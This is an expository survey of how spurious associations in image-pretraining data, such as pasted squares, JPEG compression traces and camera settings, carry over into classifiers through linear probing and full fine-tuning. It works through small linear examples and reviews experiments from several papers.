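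The variances that whitening equalised therefore came partly from the biased downstream data. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds, for example, may have enlarged the background's share of the representation. The 13.5-point gain is good evidence about how a head selects among the features it receives, but it doesn't show whether backgrounds have such high variance in an encoder straight from pretraining. Sagawa and colleagues used an encoder that had not been fine-tuned in their ResNet-18 experiment, but they varied the number of features and not the variance along them.

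## Theory: what full fine-tuning keeps and what it overwrites

A linear probe starts with a new head, so anything it inherits comes through the frozen representation. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the encoder, but it starts from the pretrained values. When the downstream dataset is small, many settings of the weights fit it equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights.

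### Directions missing from the downstream data

The simplest case is a linear classifier with no encoder. Salman and colleagues consider pretrained weights $w$ that someone continues to train on new data with the logistic loss. With labels of 0 and 1, the gradient for one example is

$$(\sigma(w \cdot x) - y)\,x,$$

where $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ is the predicted probability of label 1. This is a multiple of the input $x$, so the total change in the weights is always a combination of downstream inputs. Nothing changes along a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs, and any pretrained weight on it survives however long training lasts.

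The squared loss has the same property and makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose a classifier has pretrained weights of 0.2 on the muzzle, 0.6 on the background and 1.2 on a watermark. The muzzle coordinate is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, the background coordinate is +1 for grass and −1 for a sofa, and the watermark coordinate is 1 if there is a watermark and 0 if there isn't. The downstream data are two photographs without watermarks: a dog on grass, $x_1 = (1, 1, 0)$ with target 1, and a cat on grass, $x_2 = (-1, 1, 0)$ with target −1.

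The pretrained scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so the errors are −0.2 and 1.4. For the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$, a gradient step subtracts the error times the input, scaled by the step size. With a step size of 0.5,

$$w = (0.2,\, 0.6,\, 1.2) + 0.1\,(1, 1, 0) - 0.7\,(-1, 1, 0) = (1.0,\, 0,\, 1.2).$$

Both errors are now zero, so training stops. The weight on grass has fallen to zero because grass occurred with both labels. The watermark weight has not changed, so a watermarked cat on grass scores −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 and the classifier labels it a dog. Training from zero weights would have ended at (1, 0, 0), and the same cat would have scored −1.

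A feature can also survive when it occurs in every photograph. If the cat sits on a sofa instead, $x_2$ becomes (−1, −1, 0), and both photographs push the muzzle and background weights up by equal amounts. Training ends at (0.3, 0.7, 1.2). Any weights fit the data if the first two add up to 1. The difference between the muzzle and background weights stays at its pretrained value of −0.4, because the two features never vary separately. Training from zero would have given them weights of 0.5 each.

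Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a general version for logistic regression. If the loss has a minimum, which rules out separable data, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate converges to

$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + \text{the part of } w_{\text{init}} \text{ perpendicular to all downstream inputs},$$

where $w^{*}$ depends only on the downstream data. Pretraining therefore cannot affect predictions on inputs within the span of the downstream data, for better or worse.

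They found a similar pattern in vision transformers. When a colour tint was correlated with the label in the fine-tuning images but not in the test images, pretrained networks did hardly any better than networks trained from scratch to the same in-distribution accuracy. When tints appeared only at test time, the pretrained networks did clearly better.

Even in a linear model, pretrained weights do not always survive fully. Weight decay, a routine penalty, shrinks all weights slightly at each step, including those that receive no gradient. On separable data, the weights within the span keep growing, so a surviving watermark weight gradually matters less by comparison.

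### What changes in a deep network

The first difference is that downstream classes usually differ from the pretraining classes, so the researcher replaces the head. Any weight that the old head put on the watermark is gone, and only the encoder's response to the watermark can survive. In a two-layer linear network the score is $v \cdot Bx$, where the matrix $B$ is the encoder and $v$ is the head. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the encoder is

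$$2\,(v \cdot Bx - y)\,v\,x^{\top}.$$

If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every downstream input $x$, then $x^{\top}u = 0$ and fine-tuning never changes $Bu$. A watermark along $u$ therefore moves the representation exactly as it did before fine-tuning. As with a linear probe, it moves the score only if the new head $v$ puts weight on the direction $Bu$, so that $v \cdot Bu \neq 0$.

The second difference is that a deep network is nonlinear, and the watermark passes through the same filters as the muzzle. An update computed on unmarked photographs changes those filters, so it can also change the response to the watermark. If we replace each input with the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights, the span argument still holds approximately while the weights stay close to their starting point. Once the weights move far enough to change those gradients, the argument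 is only a guide.

How much the starting point matters also depends on the scale of the initial weights. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights, one in each layer. In one limit, fine-tuning picks the solution that fits the data with the smallest value of

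$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{|\beta_i^{\text{pre}}|},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the final coefficient on coordinate $i$ and $\beta_i^{\text{pre}}$ the pretrained one. A coordinate with four times the pretrained coefficient costs a quarter as much to use. But if the initial weights or those of the new head are very large, this preference disappears and the result does not depend on pretraining at all.

Anguita and colleagues also pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 classes of small photographs and fine-tuned it on two other classes, and they repeated this for fifty random splits. Changing the scale of the weights changed how well the fine-tuned network generalised. They did not test a spurious feature.

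Whether fine-tuning removes a shortcut also depends on the learning rate. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) found that networks pretrained with an artificial cue generally kept relying on it after fine-tuning on cue-free images at small or medium learning rates. Large rates removed the reliance, but the researchers expect them to damage useful features too.

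### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, identified a side effect of fine-tuning with a new head, which they call feature distortion. A randomly initialised head makes large errors at first, and the gradients from these errors change the encoder's features along the directions that the downstream data contain. The features stay the same in other directions. The head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer suits the unchanged ones.

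A network whose representation is a single number can show this. Its score is $v\,(b_1 m + b_2 e)$, where $v$ is the head's weight, $m$ is +1 for a dog's muzzle and −1 for a cat's, and $e$ does the same for the ears. The correct score is $4m + 2e$. Pretraining has produced $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0.5$, which is the correct 2:1 ratio, and the new head starts at $v = 1$. All the downstream photographs are close-ups that cut off the ears, so $e = 0$ and the targets are 4 for dogs and −4 for cats.

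A linear probe increases $v$ to 4, which gives the correct response to both muzzle and ears. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$, which start equal and receive equal gradients, so both end at 2. The muzzle response is again 4, but $b_2$ stays at 0.5, so the ear response is only 1 instead of 2. Both classifiers are correct on all the close-ups, but only the probe is correct on photographs that show the ears.

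Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens in two-layer linear networks when the shifted test data include directions outside the span of the training data. If the pretrained features are close enough to ideal, the fine-tuned network's error on such data stays above a positive bound throughout training, so stopping early does not solve the problem. The bound rises with the misalignment between the initial head $v_0$ and the ideal head $v_\star$, measured by $|(v_0 \cdot v_\star)^2 - (v_\star \cdot v_\star)^2|$. But if the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better than probing on data like the training data, because it can adjust the features.

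They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on data like the training data and 59.3% on the shifted data. Linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%, and was more accurate than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts.

Their measurements of the features fit the theory less closely. On Living-17, where the shifted test images show different subtypes of the same animals from those in the training images, fine-tuning moved the representations of ordinary test images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images moved less, as the theory predicts, but only by 11%. Pictures of brown bears presumably share many features with the training pictures of black bears, so few of them lie far outside the span of the training data.

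### Training a probe first

If a poor initial head causes the distortion, a researcher can train a linear probe first and fine-tune from there. In the example with the ears, the probe sets $v$ to 4, so the errors are zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove the same for any perfect pretrained features, under mild conditions. In their experiments, probing then fine-tuning averaged 85.7% accuracy on ordinary data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than either method alone. On Living-17, this method moved the representations about one seventeenth as far as full fine-tuning.

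*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) suggests that probing with the usual classification loss also keeps feature changes small, because it enlarges the head's weights. With larger weights, a small change in the representation is enough to change the output.

In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) found that training a linear probe before fine-tuning can delay feature distortion rather than prevent it. In their setting, the downstream task needs one feature that the encoder lacks. The probe compensates by putting the wrong weights on the existing features, and fine-tuning later distorts those features while correcting the weights. In a simulation with 20 pretrained features and 4,000 downstream examples, probing first eventually caused about as much distortion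 as ordinary full fine-tuning. Training the head much faster than the encoder caused almost none, and penalising the encoder for moving away from its pretrained weights also kept distortion low. These two methods should preserve unwanted features too, although Boursier and Flammarion did not test this.

The size of the problem also varies between encoders. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares probing with fine-tuning for encoders of brain-wave recordings. Fine-tuning did worse than probing in 28 of 109 comparisons. It lowered accuracy for EEGPT in 19 of 24 comparisons and raised it for CBraMod in 19 of 25. The study attributes the losses to feature distortion but did not try training a probe before fine-tuning, which would have tested that explanation.

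Limiting distortion does not stop a classifier from using a shortcut. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, treat this as a separate problem called simplicity bias, which is the tendency of networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones are more dependable. They joined photographs of ten kinds of object to handwritten digits, one digit per kind, and adapted a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to these combined images. They tested it on photographs from another collection, paired with random digits.

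When the digit matched the object in 95% of the training images, accuracy on this test was 60.2% after full fine-tuning, 79.1% for a linear probe and 84.2% for probing then fine-tuning. When the digit always matched, the accuracies were 27.0%, 77.0% and 75.5%. Full fine-tuning made the network much more dependent on the digits. Probing first prevented most of this, but when the digit always matched, fine-tuning after the probe slightly increased the dependence.

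A network trained from scratch reached only 18.2% in the 95% condition. This seems to contradict Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found that pretraining gives little protection against a correlation in the downstream data. But Trivedi and colleagues' test also changed the source of the photographs, and pretraining may have helped the network handle that change rather than ignore the digits.

Trivedi and colleagues also explain how a probe can make a shortcut persist through fine-tuning. If the probe already achieves a low loss using the simple feature, the gradients during fine-tuning may be too small to make the model use the complex one. They tried three modified probes, including one trained on representations perturbed to make its predictions uncertain. With a perfect correlation, these raised accuracy on the random pairings by 0.6 to 6.9 points compared with ordinary probing followed by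 fine-tuning.

### When preserving the encoder helps

Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that freezing the encoder makes a classifier more robust. But when Salman and colleagues planted a feature in the pretraining data, fully fine-tuned models inherited less of it than models with frozen encoders. The example with the ears shows how both can be true.

Replace the ears with the background, so that $e$ becomes $g$, which is +1 for grass, −1 for a sofa and 0 for a plain backdrop. Keep $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0.5$, and let all the downstream photographs have plain backdrops. The arithmetic is unchanged: the background response is 2 for the probe and 1 for full fine-tuning. But the correct response is now 0, so fine-tuning has halved an inherited shortcut where before it halved a useful response. (This assumes that the head starts too small. If $v$ started above 4, fine-tuning would leave a larger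 background response than probing.)

Linear probing does better than full fine-tuning under distribution shift if the pretrained features remain correct for the shifted data, and if those data differ enough from the downstream data for preserving the features to matter. Full fine-tuning inherits less of a shortcut if the pretrained features respond to something that should not affect the label. The same encoder can represent ears correctly and also respond to watermarks, so freezing it may improve accuracy on new kinds of photographs while preserving more of the watermark shortcut.

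Kumar and colleagues tested cases where their conditions fail. With an encoder whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, fine-tuning beat probing on the shifted Living-17 images, 71% to 66%. Fine-tuning also beat probing on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that closely resembles the training data, 92.3% to 82.7%. The weaker encoder was worse in general, not because of a known spurious feature, so its result supports the condition on feature quality but doesn't test whether classifiers inherit shortcuts.

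### Three predictions

The background example also predicts what happens when the downstream photographs do show grass and sofas. The table gives the final muzzle response and then the background response. The control encoder has $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$, so it does not respond to the background before fine-tuning.

| Downstream backgrounds | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning of the control |
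|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plain | 4.0, 2.0 | 4.0, 1.0 | 4.0, 2.0 | 4.0, 0 |
| Grass and sofa equally common for dogs and cats | 3.2, 1.6 | 4.0, 0 | 4.0, 0 | 4.0, 0 |
| Grass for every dog, sofa for every cat | 2.7, 1.3 | 2.4, 1.6 | 2.7, 1.3 | 2.9, 1.1 |

If the background feature is absent from the downstream data, the model still relies on it somewhat after full fine-tuning. No gradient acts on $b_2$, so the background response shrinks only relative to the muzzle response, from half of it to a quarter.

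**Correction.** If the feature appears but is uncorrelated with the label, full fine-tuning removes the reliance, because the background now causes errors that training can eliminate by reducing $b_2$ to zero. The probe can only scale the whole representation, so its background response stays at half its muzzle response. A probe on a richer representation could do better by using other entries, but it cannot separate features that the encoder has merged. Similarly, in Salman and colleagues' experiments, balancing the planted feature in the downstream data corrected the classifier after full fine-tuning but not with a frozen encoder.

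**Reinforcement.** If the feature still predicts the label, full fine-tuning strengthens the model's reliance on it. The background response rises from half the muzzle response to about two thirds of it. Only about 0.5 of the final background response of 1.6 is inherited from pretraining, since the control reaches 1.1.

*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) gives another reason to expect reinforcement. In its model, fine-tuning can reuse a coordinate from pretraining without penalty as long as the coefficient keeps its sign, while using a new coordinate incurs the usual penalty. A pretrained response to grass would then go unpenalized wherever grass still indicates a dog.

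Most biased datasets lie between the last two rows of the table. If 95% of the dogs stand on grass, the other 5% are evidence against using the background, and in this small example they would eventually reduce the fully fine-tuned model's response to the background to zero. A large network can memorise those exceptions instead, in which case reinforcement is the more likely outcome even though the correlation is imperfect.

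## Experiments that plant a spurious feature in the pretraining data

The predictions about fine-tuning came from linear models and small worked examples. Testing them on real networks requires two encoders that differ in a single association. Companies don't release such pairs, so researchers make them by altering the pretraining images and training from scratch. Salman and colleagues added a bright mark to photographs of dogs, and Stojnić and colleagues varied compression settings, whose effects people can barely see.

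### A yellow square on dogs

Salman and colleagues borrowed their method from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a fixed mark, called the trigger, to random training images and relabels them all as one class. The trained network then outputs that class whenever the trigger appears. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had already planted triggers in a stop-sign dataset and found that detectors still responded to them after fine-tuning.

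A newer, less disruptive experiment by Salman and colleagues adds a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet without changing any labels. Dogs make up 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the square becomes a cue for "some breed of dog", while the other patterns in the data stay roughly the same. The researchers trained one ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on the altered data and another on the original. They then adapted both to new tasks whose training images contained no squares. The paper's eleven downstream datasets range from 2,040 training photographs of flowers to 75,750 of food.

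At test time they added the square and recorded the attack success rate, the share of correct predictions that turned wrong. The encoder trained on the original ImageNet is the control, and the difference between its rate and that of the encoder trained on the altered data measures inheritance. The rate is less useful for comparing tasks. A prediction flips more easily when a photograph is close to the boundary between two of 500 bird species than when it shows one of ten very different objects, even if the square moves both representations equally far. The paper plots the rates without tabulating them, so the direction of its findings is easier to state than their size.

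With frozen encoders, the rate was higher for the altered encoder than for the control on many tasks. Given the theory of linear probes, this means the altered encoder represents the square partly along directions that the head uses to recognise flowers or aircraft. After full fine-tuning, the altered encoder's rates were still higher, but by less.

The result for full fine-tuning may depend on the architecture and the training settings. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with several other standard architectures, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, as the downstream task. Classifiers trained on every frozen encoder still responded to the square. But after full fine-tuning, all the other architectures seemed more robust to it than ResNet-18, which produced every result in the main text. Salman and colleagues also used the same training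 settings for full fine-tuning as for frozen encoders. Lubana and colleagues found that a large learning rate can remove reliance on an artificial cue, so a different schedule might have left the fully fine-tuned models more or less responsive to the square.

Salman and colleagues froze the encoders' weights but let the running averages in the ResNets' batch normalisation layers update on the downstream images. These layers use the averages to rescale signals inside the network, so the representation can shift a little during adaptation. The frozen condition is therefore close to a linear probe but not identical to one. The control encoder went through the same updates, so the comparison between encoders is still fair.

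### Adding the square to the downstream data

In the experiments so far, the downstream data contained no evidence against relying on the square. Salman and colleagues next added the square to downstream training images at random, equally across the classes, so that it did not predict the class. The careful researcher in the opening example might try this kind of balancing after somehow learning about the square.

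Full fine-tuning on these data corrected the classifier, but some of the bias remained when the encoder was frozen. Both results are consistent with the theory that full fine-tuning can change how the encoder responds to the square, whereas a linear head cannot separate features that the encoder has merged.

The head on the frozen encoder may also have failed because training stopped before it learned to cancel the square. The failure therefore shows that ordinary training on balanced data was not enough, but another linear head might have worked. Fitting the head to convergence under several penalties would help to test this, as would training a head to detect the square and removing that direction from the features.

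To correct the bias with random squares, the researcher has to know what the spurious feature looks like and be able to paste it onto any image, which is unusually easy with squares. Wang and Russakovsky likewise found that changing the fine-tuning data can correct an inherited bias.

### People, gender and patterns

Features in natural collections are messier than a yellow square, which has a fixed shape and is unrelated to how a dog looks, so Salman and colleagues ran three more sets of experiments. In two, they strengthened an association by choosing which photographs to include, and in the last they used associations already in ImageNet.

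| Association in pretraining | Downstream data | Control | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs appear with people, cats don't | Cats and dogs, no people | Encoder pretrained without people | Carries over | Carries over |
| Men are mostly old, women mostly young | Women only, half of them old | Encoder pretrained on balanced groups | Carries over | Carries over |
| Same | Men and women, age balanced within each | Same | Carries over | Carries over |
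| Round yellow shapes go with "tennis ball", chain patterns with "chain-link fence" | CIFAR-10 | Classifier trained from scratch | Carries over | Carries over |

The first experiment used MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The downstream data were 485 photographs of cats and 485 of dogs, none of which included a person. The classifiers built on the biased encoder were still highly sensitive to people in the test photographs.

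The researchers compared performance on photographs with and without people, rather than editing people into pictures, and such photographs differ in other ways too. A dog in a family snapshot may be smaller in the frame, or next to a sofa. These differences matter, because even the control model, pretrained without people, was slightly sensitive to people before any fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in those scenes were responsible. The evidence for inheritance is therefore that the biased encoder was more sensitive than the control, since a difference in its classifier's performance when people were present could have other causes.

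For the second experiment they pretrained encoders to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA. The biased set had 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men, and the control set had 2,500 of each. They adapted both encoders to 10,000 new faces in three versions: all women, 80% women, and half women. Each version had as many old faces as young ones within each gender. (The main text and the appendix disagree about which of the mixed versions one chart shows, but the appendix covers all three.)

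Classifiers trained downstream only on women's faces still tended to call men old, even though gender could not help or hurt during training. The proportion of men affected whether the classifier was more sensitive to male or female faces, but in all three versions the biased encoder made it more sensitive to gender than the control did. The appendix reports this for both frozen encoders and full fine-tuning.

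In theory, full fine-tuning should remove reliance on a feature that appears downstream but is uncorrelated with the label. It removed the reliance on the square, but not all of the reliance on gender. One likely reason is that gender overlaps with the core feature, age. Grey beards and receding hairlines are signs of age that appear mostly on men, so a network cannot stop responding to them without losing information about age. The network can ignore the square without any such loss, because the square carries no information about any downstream class. The network may also have fitted the 10,000 downstream faces before the correction was complete, since small errors produce small gradients, which barely change the weights. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that success with a pasted square is a poor guide to how easily fine-tuning corrects reliance on a natural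 attribute.

In both the COCO and CelebA experiments, the downstream task was the same as the pretraining task (dogs against cats in COCO, old against young in CelebA), which makes inheritance more likely. An encoder pretrained to separate dogs from cats using the presence of people as a cue will represent people along the same direction that a new dog-and-cat head needs. The tasks match less closely when someone uses an ImageNet encoder to classify aircraft, so inheritance is less likely there.

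Salman and colleagues looked for features that were associated with one ImageNet class and easy to paste onto a photograph. When they pasted a round yellow shape onto all the ImageNet images, an ordinary pretrained model's predictions shifted towards "tennis ball". A chain-like pattern shifted them towards "chain-link fence". CIFAR-10 has no class for tennis balls or fences, so there is no obvious reason for a classifier trained on it to be sensitive to either feature.

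They then pasted the same patterns onto the CIFAR-10 test images. Each class makes up a tenth of that test set, so a classifier that ignored the pattern would give each label to about a tenth of the images. Classifiers trained from scratch came close to this, but those built on the ImageNet encoder gave highly skewed predictions, whether the encoder was frozen or fully fine-tuned. Pasted hats, which shifted ImageNet predictions towards "cowboy hat", also skewed predictions on CIFAR-10. The chain pattern skewed predictions on datasets of birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the tennis ball did so on CIFAR-100 and on datasets of aircraft, birds and scenes.

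These are the paper's only results on an unaltered pretraining dataset, and their control, a network trained from scratch, is the paper's weakest. Pretrained networks might respond more strongly than networks trained from scratch to any unfamiliar object pasted onto a small picture. An encoder pretrained on ImageNet without its tennis balls would help test this, as would a pasted shape that matches no ImageNet class. The skew shows that ImageNet pretraining made the classifiers sensitive to these patterns. The sensitivity plausibly comes from the particular class labels, given the shift in the original model's predictions, but the experiment does not isolate their effect.

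*Bias and fairness in transfer learning* (2024) found that transfer learning can introduce biases in the downstream task that were not present in the original task. Comparing a transferred classifier with one trained from scratch would not distinguish these biases from those inherited from the encoder.

### Compression settings tied to classes

Stojnić and colleagues studied traces of JPEG compression that people would not notice by looking through a dataset. These faint traces in the pixels depend on the file's quality level, which controls how much detail the compression discards, and on how coarsely the file stores colour. If most photographs of one object come from a website that compresses every image the same way, the traces can help predict the label.

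JPEG settings and class labels are weakly associated in ordinary image datasets. Stojnić and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two categorical variables are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. They found values of 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a much larger version with many more classes.

To measure how these traces affect an encoder, the researchers used two diagnostics from Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. The first is a probe that measures whether the traces are present in the encoder's features. The researchers process ImageNet images with randomly assigned settings, freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its features to identify the setting. With six JPEG settings, guessing is right 16.7% of the time. For camera properties, such as manufacturer or lens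 aperture, they use photographs whose files record those properties.

The second diagnostic, the nearest-neighbour test described earlier, measures interference with recognition. A test image shares its compression setting with the reference images of either the right class or the wrong ones. The difference in accuracy between the two cases is the distraction score, and an encoder that ignored compression would score zero. For cameras, the task is to retrieve a photograph of the same thing taken with a different type of camera, while the distracting photographs come from either the same type of camera as the query or a different one. Ramos and colleagues had found that the effect of such traces depends on whether they are strongly correlated or anti-correlated with the labels, so the test compares these two extremes.

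Stojnić and colleagues planted the association by assigning each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes one of 22 compression settings, which combined eleven quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two colour settings. An image received its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise. At $p = 50\%$, about 52% of a class's images had its setting, because a few of the random settings matched by chance. About 45 classes shared each setting, so even at $p = 100\%$ the compression could narrow down the label but not determine it.

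The researchers trained a ResNet-50 at each of seven values of $p$. As the association between class and compression setting grew stronger, the setting became easier to decode from the representation, and the distraction score rose. At $p = 0$, decoding accuracy was close to chance. Two vision transformers showed the same rise. So did ResNet-50 encoders when the researchers tied classes to 13 levels of resizing instead of compression.

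Recognition accuracy on the ordinary test set also fell significantly when the association was strong, but not noticeably when it was weak. Accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images, so a developer who tested the encoder only on data from the same source would have seen an improvement.

Stojnić and colleagues also tested a variant in which they tied a fraction of the classes completely to their settings and gave the images of all other classes random settings. Sensitivity rose with the fraction of tied classes, and they judge the effect stronger than when every class was partly tied. An average for a whole dataset can therefore hide a few classes in which the trace is a very reliable cue.

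### Spread to settings that nobody planted

As the link between JPEG settings and classes grew stronger, linear probes also became better at identifying the amount of resizing, the camera maker, and the aperture. None of these had a planted link to the labels. The encoders had evidently learned to keep a broad range of fine pixel detail rather than just detect the 22 compression settings.

Measurements inside the network suggest how this happens. ResNet-50 has five blocks of layers, and a probe on the output of the second block could already identify the compression setting well, regardless of how the network had been trained. Probes on the third block's output did better still. After that, decoding got worse in the network trained on the original ImageNet but kept improving up to the last block in the one trained with a strong planted association. Decoding of resizing followed the same pattern.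 The early layers thus encoded the information even without the planted association, which kept the later layers from discarding it as an ordinary network mostly does.

Reductions in sensitivity also spread when the researchers tried to make networks trained on the original ImageNet less sensitive. In one method, they trained with extra blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey. In the other, they added a linear layer to the finished encoder and trained it, using only JPEG settings, to make those settings hard to decode. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with decoding as accuracy in per cent and distraction in percentage points.

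| Training | Decoding JPEG (guessing: 16.7) | Decoding resizing (guessing: 33.3) | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction | Camera distraction | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 63.4 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| Extra image changes | 30.7 | 53.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| Added linear layer | 31.2 | 56.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 46.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

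The added layer reduced distraction from resizing and camera type, although its training involved neither. The table also shows that a feature can remain detectable even when the model relies on it less. With the added layer, a probe could still identify the JPEG setting 31.2% of the time, nearly twice the rate of guessing, but distraction had fallen by 70%, from 2.7 points to 0.8.

These traces are spurious for telling dogs from cats, but they can be useful for detecting generated images, which differ from photographs in this kind of fine detail. Stojnić and colleagues found that encoders with a strong planted association detected generated images better than the encoder trained on the original ImageNet, which averaged 57.3% on a test where chance is about 50%. Removing an encoder's sensitivity to these traces would make it safer for classifying animals but worse at detecting generated images.

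### Camera settings in captioned photographs

ImageNet encoders learn from class labels, whereas many newer encoders learn to match photographs with their captions. To test whether the same thing happens in these newer encoders, Stojnić and colleagues used Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images from the web. About 40 million of its images still carry a record of the camera settings. The researchers sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that camera settings are correlated with topic. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

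They drew three subsets of 6.4 million from these images. The first was a random sample, with a Cramér's V of 0.255. To strengthen the association between topics and camera details in the second, they kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity, which gave a value of 0.396. To weaken it in the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which gave 0.166. They trained a ResNet-50 on each subset with the method used for CLIP, OpenAI's encoder for images and text.

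Distraction was consistently higher after training on the stronger subset than on the random sample, and it tended to be lower after training on the weaker subset. Two other architectures gave consistent results. The diagnostic probes were less conclusive, because the strength of the association did not clearly change how well they identified the settings. A study that relied on probes alone might have concluded that the association made no difference.

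This experiment is more realistic than the JPEG one, but the comparison is less controlled. In the JPEG experiment, every encoder was trained on the same photographs with different compression. In the LAION experiment, each encoder was trained on different photographs, and the selection changed which topics appeared with which cameras. Overall topic proportions stayed broadly similar, but selecting 40 topics for each combination may also have reduced the variety of scenes. That could explain some of the difference in recognition, which was best after training on the weaker subset and worst after training on the stronger one.

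### Does a stronger association transfer more?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a stronger correlation in pretraining makes the final classifier more sensitive to the spurious feature. Salman and colleagues varied the share of dog photographs that carried the yellow square and then adapted the encoders to CIFAR-10. The resulting classifiers were sensitive to the square even when only a small share of the photographs had carried it, but sensitivity showed no clear trend as the share increased. Salman and colleagues concluded that the strength of the correlation in pretraining does not affect the final classifier. Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity rose steadily as the correlation grew stronger.

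Part of the disagreement arises because "strength" means something different in each experiment. In the square experiment, only dogs ever had a square, so a square always indicated a dog, whether 10% or 100% of the dogs had one. If dogs make up 11.8% of the images, the correlation coefficient rises from about 0.30 at 10% to 1 at 100%, but only because more dogs have squares. In the JPEG experiment, raising $p$ made the cue itself more reliable. At $p = 10\%$, only about 14% of the images with a given setting came from the classes assigned to it, and at $p = 80\%$ about 81% did.

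A network may need few examples to learn a perfectly reliable cue. About 150,000 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images show dogs, so putting an identical yellow square on 1% of the dog images gives 1,500 examples. That may be enough for the network to learn to detect the square, after which further examples add little. A compression setting that is right 14% of the time is a weak cue however often it appears, and a network gains more from it as it becomes more reliable.

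But this can't be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues' original model did become more sensitive to the square on ImageNet as the share of marked dogs increased. The trend disappeared only after they replaced the head and trained on CIFAR-10. Stojnić and colleagues never took that step. Their nearest-neighbour test for the JPEG encoders uses the same ImageNet classes as pretraining and has no head to train, so the two studies agree on the original task.

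With a new head, the classifier's response to a feature may no longer match the encoder's. For a linear head, the square changes a score by the distance it moves the representation, multiplied by the head's weight along that direction. A shift of 2 units with a weight of 0.5 changes the score by 1, as does a shift of 4 units with a weight of 0.25. The head is trained on photographs of aeroplanes, frogs and lorries without squares, so its weight along the square's direction depends partly on how the representations of those objects happen to overlap with that direction. If this overlap varies a lot between encoders, it can hide a trend in the size of the shift.

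The measures differ as well. The attack success rate depends on both the encoder's response and how far the test images lie from the boundary. The square experiment also tests carry-over, while the nearest-neighbour test measures an encoder's vulnerability on the assisted route, because the reference images in that test contain the correlation. The two measures need not depend on dose in the same way.

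The planted associations also differ in scope. The square appeared in at most about 12% of the ImageNet images and gave no information about the other 882 classes. Every image has a compression setting, and at high values of $p$ this setting was informative about all 1,000 classes. In plots of the representations at $p = 100\%$, photographs separated clearly by compression, but those of two different classes were almost completely mixed. An association this broad changes what the whole encoder represents, whereas the square may require only a small addition to the representation.

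The square experiment found no trend, but this is weaker evidence than the trend found in the JPEG experiment. The square result comes from one architecture and one downstream dataset, with five trials for each point, so variation between encoders could hide a modest rise. It supports the conclusion that a feature can be rare in the pretraining data and still carry over. It doesn't support the claim that reducing the correlation is pointless, because the experiment never made the square less reliable, for example by putting squares on some cats and lorries as well. The JPEG experiment didn't test whether the rise persists when linear probes are trained on a new task.

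### From planted to natural associations

Planting a spurious feature is a good way to test whether an association in the pretraining data causes sensitivity to that feature, because the researcher controls the association. Both studies show that it can. But that control also limits what the results show about encoders that people download. Neither study measures how many such associations a natural dataset contains, or how often one matters for a new task. Salman and colleagues chose tennis balls and fences because they were strong cues and easy to paste, so their examples can't be used to estimate either.

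The natural associations are also much weaker than most of the planted ones. Cramér's V is roughly equal to $p$ in the JPEG experiment, so the original ImageNet's value of 0.047 is below even $p = 10\%$. To connect the planted results to natural data, Stojnić and colleagues compared released encoders pretrained on ImageNet and on ImageNet-21k. Across four architectures, the ImageNet-21k versions encoded the settings more strongly and were more distracted by them, as the stronger association in ImageNet-21k would predict. But ImageNet-21k is also larger and has more classes with finer distinctions, and an encoder may keep more fine detail simply because it has to separate thousands of similar categories.

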